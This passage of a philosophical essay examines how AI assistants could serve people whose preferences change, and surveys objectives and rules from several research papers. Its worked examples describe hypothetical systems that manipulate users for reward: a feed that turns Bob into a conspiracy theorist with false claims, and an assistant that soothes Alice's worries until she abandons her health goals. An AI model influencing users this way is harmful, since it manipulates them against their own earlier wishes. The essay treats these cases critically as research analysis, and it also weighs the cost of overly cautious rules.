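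If the full theory is true, the difficulty is ignorance about value. The survival reading would stand, because an assistant could know all of Bob's stated preferences and still not know what is valuable. The no-answer and literal readings would both be false. If a woman had wanted the same bad thing all her life, her assistant would face much the same problem as Bob's.

### Acting without knowing the right answer

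Designers who believe there is a right answer but don't know it still have to build something. They face normative uncertainty, which means they are unsure what they ought to do even though they know the relevant non-moral facts. Pettigrew mentions this problem as another case of combining judgements, with rival moral theories in place of selves.

Suppose the designers take two views about Bob seriously. On the first, natural Bob's ratings decide everything. On the second, each moment counts as the Bob of that moment rates it. They are 60 percent confident in the first view and 40 percent confident in the second. Over ten steps, starting with natural Bob, the scores are:

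| | Never expose Bob | Always expose Bob |
|---|---|---|
| First view | 100 | −1,000 |
| Second view | 100 | 800 |
| Average, weighted by confidence | 100 | −280 |
| The same average, with the second view's scores multiplied by five | 260 | 1,000 |

Both the average and the more probable view favour leaving Bob alone, but in the last row the average favours exposure. The multiplication changes only how much is at stake under the second view compared with the first, and Bob's ratings don't settle this. The designers could avoid the comparison by always acting on the view they find most probable, but they would then ignore a 40 percent chance of serious wrongdoing just as they would a 1 percent chance.

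To act well under normative uncertainty, the designers therefore need a degree of confidence in each view, a way to compare the stakes, and a rule for combining confidence with stakes. They may also be unsure which rule to use. If they asked Bob, the moral opinions they got would depend on which version of him they asked.

Every decision about how to serve someone needs some normative premise, even if the person's preferences never change. Usually an assistant can decide most things from one modest premise, that it should help people get what they want as long as nobody else suffers. But when Bob's selves disagree, that premise doesn't determine an action until someone specifies whose wants count. The survival reading is therefore more than the truism that facts alone never tell us what we ought to do.

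### When several choices are permissible

Perhaps the answer the designers are looking for doesn't exist, because it is indeterminate which self Franklin should favour. It would then be permissible for him to give to either health charities or educational ones. Pettigrew discusses a similar position about belief, called permissivism. For example, the evidence about a possible stock-market crash might justify any confidence between 44 and 47 percent, so someone who drifted from 45 to 46 percent without learning anything new would have made no mistake.

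Uncertainty and indeterminacy call for different attitudes. If there is a right answer that Franklin doesn't know, he has a reason to keep thinking and may later discover that he chose wrongly, but if the answer is indeterminate, he can stop looking and just choose.

Someone who can't decide between two options may find it difficult to tell why. Suppose Aneri can't decide between her two careers, and the police then offer her an extra £100 a year. If the careers were exactly equal before the offer, the money should settle it. If she still can't decide, they weren't exactly equal. There may be no fact about which is better, or there may be a fact that she can't see clearly enough for £100 to matter. More thought might or might not help her tell which is true.

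Indeterminacy also doesn't make every choice permissible. It could be fine to encourage Taylor to become either a cook or a teacher, but wrong to leave Taylor stuck. Someone still has to say which options are permissible, and Taylor's conflicting selves can't do this alone unless they happen to agree. An assistant can't pick afresh each time either. If it encouraged cookery school one term and teacher training the next, each choice might be permissible, but Taylor would never qualify as a cook or a teacher.

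This is a fairly mild form of the no-answer reading, and it fits what Carroll and colleagues say about everyday life. They doubt that anyone can define the optimal way to treat a person whose preferences change, but observe that people generally help one another acceptably without a theory of how to do it. That could also be true if there were a right answer and people usually came close to it. If the indeterminacy view is correct, so is the survival reading, because stated preferences can't determine a unique answer that doesn't exist. The literal reading doesn't follow, since a choice between two flatmates' fixed preferences could be just as indeterminate.

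### How far eight objectives take the argument

Carroll and colleagues' main evidence for their claim is that none of their eight objectives gives satisfactory results. They apply each to five small examples: Bob, Derek, the clickbait reader, Diana, and the man who drinks too little water. They mark the resulting policies as desirable, undesirable or hard to assess. When several policies tie, they assess the one that seems worst.

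| Objective | Examples in which they call the policy undesirable |
|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob |
| Final reward | Bob, Derek |
| Initial reward | Bob if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, Derek, clickbait |
| Natural shifts reward | Derek, clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | None |
| Myopic reward | Bob once he is a conspiracy theorist, Derek, clickbait, the water drinker |
| Privileged reward | Depends on the self the designers choose |
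| ParetoUD | None |

They describe these verdicts as their own normative judgments and accept that readers may disagree. A reader who thinks it is acceptable for Derek to sacrifice his happiness for poetry would remove him from the table, leaving final reward and natural shifts reward with one failure each.

Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD have no failures of this kind, but they can be criticized as too cautious. Their caution counts as a failure only if one judges that the good a bolder system could do is worth the risk of bad influence. Many people would agree that it is, especially for tutors and therapists, but none of these five examples clearly shows the cautious objectives preventing good influence. Diana's example comes closest, but it is doubtful.

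The argument shows that each objective on the list has some drawback, but not that every possible objective has one. Arrow's theorem rules out a whole class of voting methods, but only because it starts from conditions that an acceptable method should meet. Carroll and colleagues don't set such conditions or claim such a theorem. They say their examples prove that the objectives they consider fail in some cases.

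A general proof that no objective works would be hard to find, because an objective can assign any number to any complete history. If there is a right way to treat Bob, some objective gives 1 to every history in which the system treats him that way and 0 to all the others. Designers would need to know the right treatment already to write this objective, so it can't guide them. But it would still exist, and a theorem could exclude it only by limiting what objectives may refer to. The comparison between Bob and Diana has such a limit, since it covers only rules that ignore what the situations and actions stand for.

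The list also leaves out some serious candidates. All eight objectives add up ratings step by step, but the value of a life may not be the sum of its moments. A life whose years rate 3, 5 and 7 has the same total as one whose years rate 7, 5 and 3, yet many people would prefer the life that improves. Writers such as David Velleman and Connie Rosati have examined how the order and story of a life affect how well it goes, but none of the eight objectives reflects this. Carroll and colleagues briefly tried some standard ways of combining different people's welfare, including one that favours whoever is worst off. These didn't seem to handle influence any better, but the researchers call this work preliminary.

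Several of the eight formulas resemble methods that engineers already use, so their failures are good evidence that the obvious formulas are inadequate. The failures are much weaker evidence that there is no right answer, because we would expect the same failures if the right answer depended on something all eight leave out, such as whether the system lied to Bob.

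## What follows for the objectives given to AI systems

If the right way to treat Bob depends on whether the system lied to him, designers won't find it by measuring his preferences more accurately. Better measurement can even lead to worse treatment. Suppose a system maximises real-time reward over ten steps, and its model of Bob wrongly predicts that conspiracy theories will never change his mind. Every exposure then scores −100 in the model, so the system leaves him alone. Once engineers correct the model, it accurately predicts that constant exposure will yield a total reward of 800 and inaction only 100, so the system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

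Developers choose whose preferences count even if they never consider the question, because they have to collect ratings from people at some particular time. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot for a man called Charlie. Its developers learn his preferences at the start, then train the chatbot to score well by them over long simulated conversations. If Charlie begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them. His opinions on the day he signed up outrank his later ones only because the developers recorded them first.

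Leaving preference change out of the model doesn't make an AI system neutral, because the system will still affect what people want. Carroll and colleagues compare the omission to "fairness through unawareness", the hope that a lender will treat applicants fairly if it deletes race from its records, when it may still discriminate by postcode. Every objective therefore contains a choice about which of a person's past, present and future selves count. Designers can make that choice openly, so that users can object to it, or let it depend on when they happened to collect their data.

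### Acting only where every self agrees

The most cautious open choice is to help a person only in ways that none of their selves would object to. Carroll and colleagues call a policy π unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every reachable self θ

where π₀ is the inaction policy and EU_θ is self θ's expected total, as before. Inaction always passes this test, so the rule also requires Pareto efficiency: the system must not choose a passing policy if another one is better for some self and worse for none.

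The rule compares each self's ratings only with its own ratings of inaction, so it needs no common scale. Halving influenced Bob's numbers reversed the result when we averaged the two Bobs, but it has no effect under this rule. A self also gains nothing by exaggerating its objection, since a mild objection already blocks the policy.

Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, shows how the rule can permit help. The numbers here are invented, but they fit Carroll and colleagues' description:

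| Whose ratings, per year | Staying stuck | Cooking | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided Taylor | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Taylor as a cook | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Taylor as a teacher | 0 | 4 | 10 |

All three Taylors rate both careers above staying stuck, so the system may persuade Taylor to take up either. It isn't allowed to wait a year first, because all three would prefer Taylor to start now. But the rule doesn't determine whether Taylor should take up cooking or teaching. Switching from one to the other helps one Taylor and hurts another, so both options are efficient, and so is tossing a coin to decide between them.

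The system would lose this permission if it could also produce a fourth Taylor, who has come to love having no commitments and rates staying stuck 6 and either career 5. That one-point difference would rule out both careers, however unlikely this Taylor is ever to exist. Since a more persuasive system can produce more selves, an upgrade could leave a helpful assistant unable to help. Designers could have the system ignore very unlikely selves, but they would have to choose the probability below which a self is ignored.

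In Bob's case the rule permits only inaction. One exposure in ten steps would raise influenced Bob's total from −1,000 to −800 but lower natural Bob's from 100 to −10. Even a small chance of exposure lowers natural Bob's expected total, so the rule forbids that too. Most people will welcome this result, but the rule also forbids Diana's trainer to nudge her off the couch, because her ratings have the same structure.

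The rule also protects whatever would have happened anyway. Suppose instead that Bob is already a conspiracy theorist and won't recover by himself, but would change his mind if he saw honest evidence. If influenced Bob would rather not see it, the rule forbids the system from showing it to him, even though natural Bob would be grateful for it. A self who dislikes the default can't change it unless the others agree, so any self who likes it can block the change.

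The rule isn't always cautious. In one example, a man will drink as much water as he wants to only if the system makes him anxious about dehydration. His calm self rates one unit −1 and two units 0. His anxious self rates two units −5 and one unit lower still. Both selves prefer two units, so making him anxious passes the test, and Carroll and colleagues list it as a policy the rule would select. The anxiety doesn't affect the comparison because the anxious self subtracts the same amount for it however much he drinks. Counting it against the policy would require comparing how the anxious man feels with how the calm man felt, and the rule doesn't make such comparisons. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess. They also describe the rule as guaranteeing no harm to any self, but here that guarantee still allows the system to make a calm man anxious.

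Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would often recommend inaction in practice, since inaction always passes, and that robustness on its own makes alignment trivial. The first objection is probably right, since one self can easily block a policy. The second goes too far, because the efficiency requirement forces the system to help whenever all the selves would gain, as Taylor's do.

### The price of caution and the price of judgement

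Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off. Designers who try to add value only where it is unambiguous risk building systems that do very little, while those who judge for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable risk causing unacceptable influence. If a system has no unambiguously good actions available, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build it.

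The case for caution depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose that influencing someone does 10 points of good if the influence is legitimate and 100 points of harm if it isn't. Acting is then better than doing nothing only if designers judge correctly more than about 91 percent of the time, because 100/110 ≈ 0.91. If the harm is 20 points, the threshold falls to two thirds. Designers could therefore reasonably choose different levels of caution for a piano tutor and a political news feed. But someone has to choose the numbers, and people who disagree about whether influenced Bob has been harmed will choose different ones.

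Kanwal and Tran similarly propose that the requirements on a system should grow with its influence. A simple model of people's preferences could be enough for a tool they use briefly, while a companion that remembers them for years would have to meet stricter conditions. This is a sensible way to decide which systems need more care, but it doesn't settle what that care involves.

Refusing to judge also harms people. A pupil who would have come to love mathematics loses something if her tutor avoids changing what she cares about, but nobody will complain on her behalf. Designers can therefore easily underestimate the harm done by caution, just as commercial pressure makes it easy for them to underestimate the harm done by influence.

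### Different rules for different domains

Designers might avoid a general answer by writing a separate rule for each domain. A fitness trainer could follow the goals its user set at the start, a shopping assistant could follow the latest order, and a news feed could avoid shifting anyone's politics. These rules would easily handle the cases of Bob and Diana, since the rule for trainers would permit nudges and the rule for feeds would forbid political conversion.

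The approach works best for systems with one job. It works poorly for a social media feed, because a single post can fall under several rules at once. A general assistant has the same problem when Alice, who is on a diet, asks it to order fast food. Under the shopping rule it would place the order, but under the health rule it would resist. Someone has to decide which domain the request belongs to, and that decision determines whether the assistant serves her desire for fast food or her desire to keep to her diet.

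Separate rules for each domain still require the choice, but they break it into smaller ones. People who disagree about how much authority past selves have in general may still agree that a trainer can send a reminder at seven in the morning. Specialists can write the rules for their own fields, and a mistake in one rule needn't spread to the others.

### Asking first and allowing a change of mind

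An assistant could also ask people in advance how it should treat their later changes of mind. Nobody asked Alice this when she told her assistant to refuse all future requests. She might have wanted the instruction to be permanent, or a reminder, or the option to cancel it after waiting a day.

The waiting period is useful because it can change which option she prefers when she considers cancelling her instruction. In the earlier example of discounting, a burger is worth 10 and a health benefit a day later is worth 16, each divided by one plus the days of delay. If cancelling takes effect only after d days, then when she considers it, the burger is worth 10/(1 + d) to her and the benefit 16/(2 + d). The burger is worth more only if d is below two thirds of a day, or 16 hours.

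| Waiting period | Burger, valued now | Health benefit, valued now | Does she cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | Yes |
| 10 hours | 7.1 | 6.6 | Yes |
| 1 day | 5 | 5.3 | No |
| 1 day, if the benefit is now worth only 8 to her | 5 | 2.7 | Yes |

With a one-day wait, a passing craving no longer makes her cancel, but a lasting change in how much she values her health still does. The assistant doesn't have to work out which kind of change has happened, because she cancels only if she still wants to after the wait.

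However, somebody has to set the length of the wait, which can decide the outcome: the later Alice always wins if there is no wait, and the earlier one wins if it lasts ten years. If Alice chooses the length when she gives the instruction, the earlier Alice decides, and she might choose ten years. The developers could set a maximum to protect the later Alice, but that would limit what the earlier one can commit herself to.

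Waiting does not separate good changes from bad ones either. If the assistant has spent months soothing Alice's worries about her health, she will still want the fast food tomorrow and next month. Consent has the same problem, because influenced Bob would gladly agree to see more conspiracy theories. His consent protects him only if the system asks before it has influenced him. If the system asks again every week, each answer holds for a week, which in practice favours Bob's most recent preferences.

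These arrangements do let people make part of the decision themselves instead of leaving it all to the designers. They suit someone like Alice, who can foresee the conflict, better than someone whose preferences change in ways they would never have thought to plan for.

### The norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an AI system should aim to meet the standards that suit its social role, rather than aim to satisfy preferences at all. A system with a narrow job would follow the standards of that job, and a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. The people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards.

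Preferences would still matter, because a good assistant pays attention to what people want, but the assistant's role would help determine which of those preferences it should act on. If Alice orders a burger from a waiter, he brings it. If she tells her dietitian she is about to order one, the dietitian reminds her of their plan. A friend who has promised to keep her to the diet may refuse to drive her to the restaurant. All three know the same facts about Alice but respond differently, and few people would say that any of them has treated her badly.

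Roles therefore distinguish cases that the dynamic-reward model treats as the same. Bob's and Diana's ratings are identical, but Diana's trainer has the job of getting her to exercise, while no one has given a news feed the job of converting Bob. A role also stays the same when the person's preferences change. If a system's score depends on whether it acted as a good assistant would, it can't improve that score by making Alice easier to please.

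No one has settled what a good general-purpose AI assistant does. We could borrow norms from secretaries, friends, doctors or librarians, but they treat a change of mind differently: a secretary usually follows the latest instruction, while a friend may argue. Existing norms can also be wrong. Many doctors once thought it right to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient, and doing so followed the standards of their profession.

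Agreement among the people affected is meant to deal with this, but Alice is one of those people. If she takes part while she is dieting, she will ask for assistants that hold people to their plans, and a year later she may ask for assistants that don't interfere. In a large population, some people will be at each stage at any given time, so the conflict between the earlier and later Alice becomes a conflict between different people. The choice remains, but more people can take part in it. They can argue with each other, propose compromises and revise the standard later, which the earlier and later Alice can't do.

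In practice, developers write many of these standards. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that set out how their models should behave, and any such document implies positions on changing preferences, even if it never mentions them. A rule to respect people's decisions about their own lives favours the present self, while a rule to protect their long-term interests favours later selves or the developer's view of what is good for people. A rule against reliance that people wouldn't endorse on reflection relies on the judgement of an idealised self, whom nobody can consult. A ban on manipulation limits how preferences may be changed rather than directly favouring any self, so it needs an account of which changes are legitimate.

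These rules can conflict. When Alice asks for fast food, respect for her decisions supports ordering it, but concern for her long-term interests supports talking her out of it. If she has depended on the assistant's encouragement for a year, a rule about reliance might count against continuing to encourage her, even though she asked for it. What happens to her then depends on which rule takes priority, so the order of priority deserves as much scrutiny as the rules themselves.

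Another possible drawback of shared rules is that they make subcultures more alike. In one version of the mathematical model in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, developers give every assistant the same values, and each assistant draws its user towards them. Differences between subcultures then shrink, even when people have little influence on each other. Because the model assumes that assistants pull users this way, the result isn't evidence that real assistants have this effect, but it is a reason to want several sets of standards rather than one.

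### Limits on how preferences may form

Kanwal and Tran would have a system improve a person's well-being as far as it can, subject to five limits on how it may change them:

1. It should not cause lasting conflict between what the person wants in the moment and their goals, identity and values.
2. The person should not regret how things went when they look back at the end.
3. It should not shift their preferences too far or too fast, compared with some baseline.
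4. It should not make the factual beliefs behind their preferences less accurate.
5. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

These limits handle Bob's case well when applied together. Influenced Bob does not regret his conversion, so the second limit alone would allow the system to convert him. But the system converts him with false claims, which the fourth limit forbids.

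The assistant that soothes Alice's worries is a harder case. It reduces the conflict between her appetite and her goals because she gives up the goals, and she doesn't regret giving them up. If the assistant only changed the subject whenever she mentioned her health, it may not have told her anything false. Only the limit on how far it can shift her preferences could then rule it out, and that depends on how large a shift the designers allow and what they compare it with.

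Kanwal and Tran define that limit as follows. At each time t, the system's influence is the distance between the person's expected preferences under its policy and under the baseline policy:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

Here d is some measure of distance, and π₀ is whatever baseline the designers choose. The sum of these distances must stay within a budget B, and no single distance may exceed a maximum. If natural Bob counts as 0, influenced Bob counts as 1, and the baseline is inaction, a budget of 1 allows the system to expose him once for certain, or to take a 10 percent chance of exposing him at each of ten steps. The same budget allows Diana's trainer the same number of nudges, because it limits the amount of influence regardless of direction.

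The formula also misses some changes because it compares averages. If a system is equally likely to make someone much more cautious or much bolder, the two changes cancel out and the distance is zero, even though the system is certain to change the person. Carroll and colleagues' definition would count this as influence because it compares the probability of each sequence of selves.

Kanwal and Tran don't claim to avoid normative choices. They say that their five limits are one possible set, and that comparing a system's effects with what would happen without it is a poor guide when addiction or discrimination is already shaping someone's preferences. For a teaching system, they suggest that the baseline might be a human tutor. They also assume that the person has a true level of well-being over the whole course of events, which the system tries to estimate. In Bob's case, much of the dispute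 is about whether that level exists and what it consists of. Their proposal replaces one large choice with several smaller ones (a baseline, a budget, a measure of regret), and its main merit is that designers would have to write them down.

### Keeping up with changing norms

An assistant that learns from what people wanted in the past may hold them back when the world changes. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, researchers at Google DeepMind model this with three quantities: the user's values, the assistant's estimate of those values, and the values that would serve the user best in the current social environment. The environment drifts. The user learns from it at rate w, the assistant updates its estimate of the user at rate λ, and conversations with the assistant pull the user back towards that estimate with strength α. If the environment drifts at a steady speed v, the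 user ends up trailing behind it by

(α + λ) / (λw) · v

At the simulations' standard settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the user trails the environment by 40 steps' worth of drift, compared with 20 for a user the assistant doesn't influence. If the assistant learns five times as fast, the lag falls to 24 steps. The researchers connect this result to Pettigrew's proposal to weigh past, present and future selves. They argue that an assistant that learns only from the past gives all the weight to past selves.

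Their remedy is to weaken the assistant's pull on the user when the user has fallen far behind, and restore it when the user catches up. In their simulation of a sudden change in norms, this lets the user leave behind outdated values that a constant pull would have kept in place. It works better if the assistant also learns faster during the change, because otherwise its old estimate pulls the user back afterwards.

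To do this, the assistant must know how far the user is from the values that suit the environment, so someone has to specify those values. The researchers assume that they exist and that users do better the closer they get to them. If a pacifist's country is turning militaristic, she falls further behind every year by this measure, and her assistant should hold her less firmly to her old convictions so that she can adapt. The researchers make no ethical prescriptions and note that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity. Their result gives a good reason to keep an assistant's picture of someone up to date, but it doesn't show that the person ought to change with her society, because that is an assumption of the model.

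### What the assistant should do for Alice

Each approach can be applied to both versions of Alice's story.

| Approach | Alice asks for fast food | The assistant could soothe her worries |
|---|---|---|
| Acting only where every self agrees | Doesn't order it, but may suggest a meal that both Alices prefer to nothing | Doesn't, because the earlier Alice would object |
| Rules by domain | Refuses under the health rule, orders under the shopping rule | Doesn't under the health rule; a shopping rule may not cover it |
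| A commitment with a one-day wait | Orders it tomorrow if she still wants it | Doesn't, unless she agreed to it beforehand |
| The norms of a role | Reminds her of her first request, then probably does as she asks | Doesn't, since she asked for help with her health |
| Kanwal and Tran's limits | Depends on how the designers weigh her craving against her long-term goals | May, if it says nothing false and stays within the budget |
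| *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* | Orders it once its estimate of her values has caught up | Not covered, because the model's assistant only pulls her towards her past values |

The result in the first row depends heavily on what would happen by default. If no food arrives unless the assistant orders it, the earlier Alice can block the burger. But suppose Alice has a standing order for a burger every Friday, which will arrive unless the assistant cancels it. Cancelling is now the departure from inaction, and the Alice who wants the burger can block the cancellation. The result has reversed, even though the rule and both Alices' preferences are the same.

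For an ordinary adult and an ordinary burger, a combination of these approaches seems best. When Alice gives her first instruction, the assistant should ask how she wants to be able to cancel it, and suggest a day's wait. If they didn't arrange this, the assistant should remind her of what she asked for and why, offer something both the earlier and the present Alice might like, and place the order if she insists. This assumes that competent adults may decide what to eat, and that a reminder takes fair account of what she wanted earlier. Someone who thinks her first instruction was a binding request will reject the second assumption. Both assumptions also look weaker if she is so ill that one meal could put her in hospital.

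The soothing assistant is easier to judge because it worked against Alice's request. Most of the approaches rule that out, and one might allow it, but only if the designers set a generous budget. Comforting Alice when she is upset would be different, as long as the assistant wasn't using comfort to get her to abandon her request.

### Acceptable conduct without a theory of the best

Nothing shows that this treatment of Alice is the best possible. Carroll and colleagues think this may not matter. People generally help each other acceptably without a theory of what is best, which makes the researchers cautiously optimistic that AI systems could make acceptable trade-offs too. They compare this to other fields where people carry on despite impossibility results, as countries still hold elections despite Arrow's theorem.

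Acceptability is an easier aim partly because people with different theories can agree on what is acceptable. One designer might think that natural Bob's ratings should decide, while another prefers real-time reward. Over ten steps, the first would never expose Bob and the second always would. The first can't accept converting Bob, but the second can accept that leaving him alone does him no wrong, even if he misses out on some satisfaction. They can therefore agree to leave him alone without settling whose theory is right.

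One objection is that "acceptable" also needs a standard. Influenced Bob rates inaction at −1,000, so he is unlikely to call it acceptable, and the two designers agreed only because neither of them asked him. Asking every Bob would bring back the unanimity requirement and its limits. The designers could instead ask only the Bobs whose preferences were formed in the right way, but then they would need to specify which ways of forming preferences count as right.

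Everyday practice may also be a poor guide for machines. A friend who tries to talk you out of a burger knows you imperfectly, gives up after a while, and can be persuaded by you in turn. An assistant that knew exactly how each remark would change you, and that advised millions of other people at once, would have no close human counterpart. Influence can also change what people find acceptable. The soothed Alice finds nothing wrong with what her assistant did. If a whole population came to feel as she does, people surveyed would say that soothing people out of their goals was acceptable, and someone would have to decide whether to trust those answers or the standards people held before.

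The objection shows that designers who aim for acceptability still need normative premises, though these may be weaker. Courts ask whether a doctor took reasonable care, not whether she gave the best possible treatment, and have long done so without a theory of the good life. They compare new cases with old ones and allow appeals. Something similar seems feasible for an assistant that takes food orders, because people have long experience of waiters, dietitians and friends. It will be much harder for an assistant that can choose which of a person's possible future wants to bring about.
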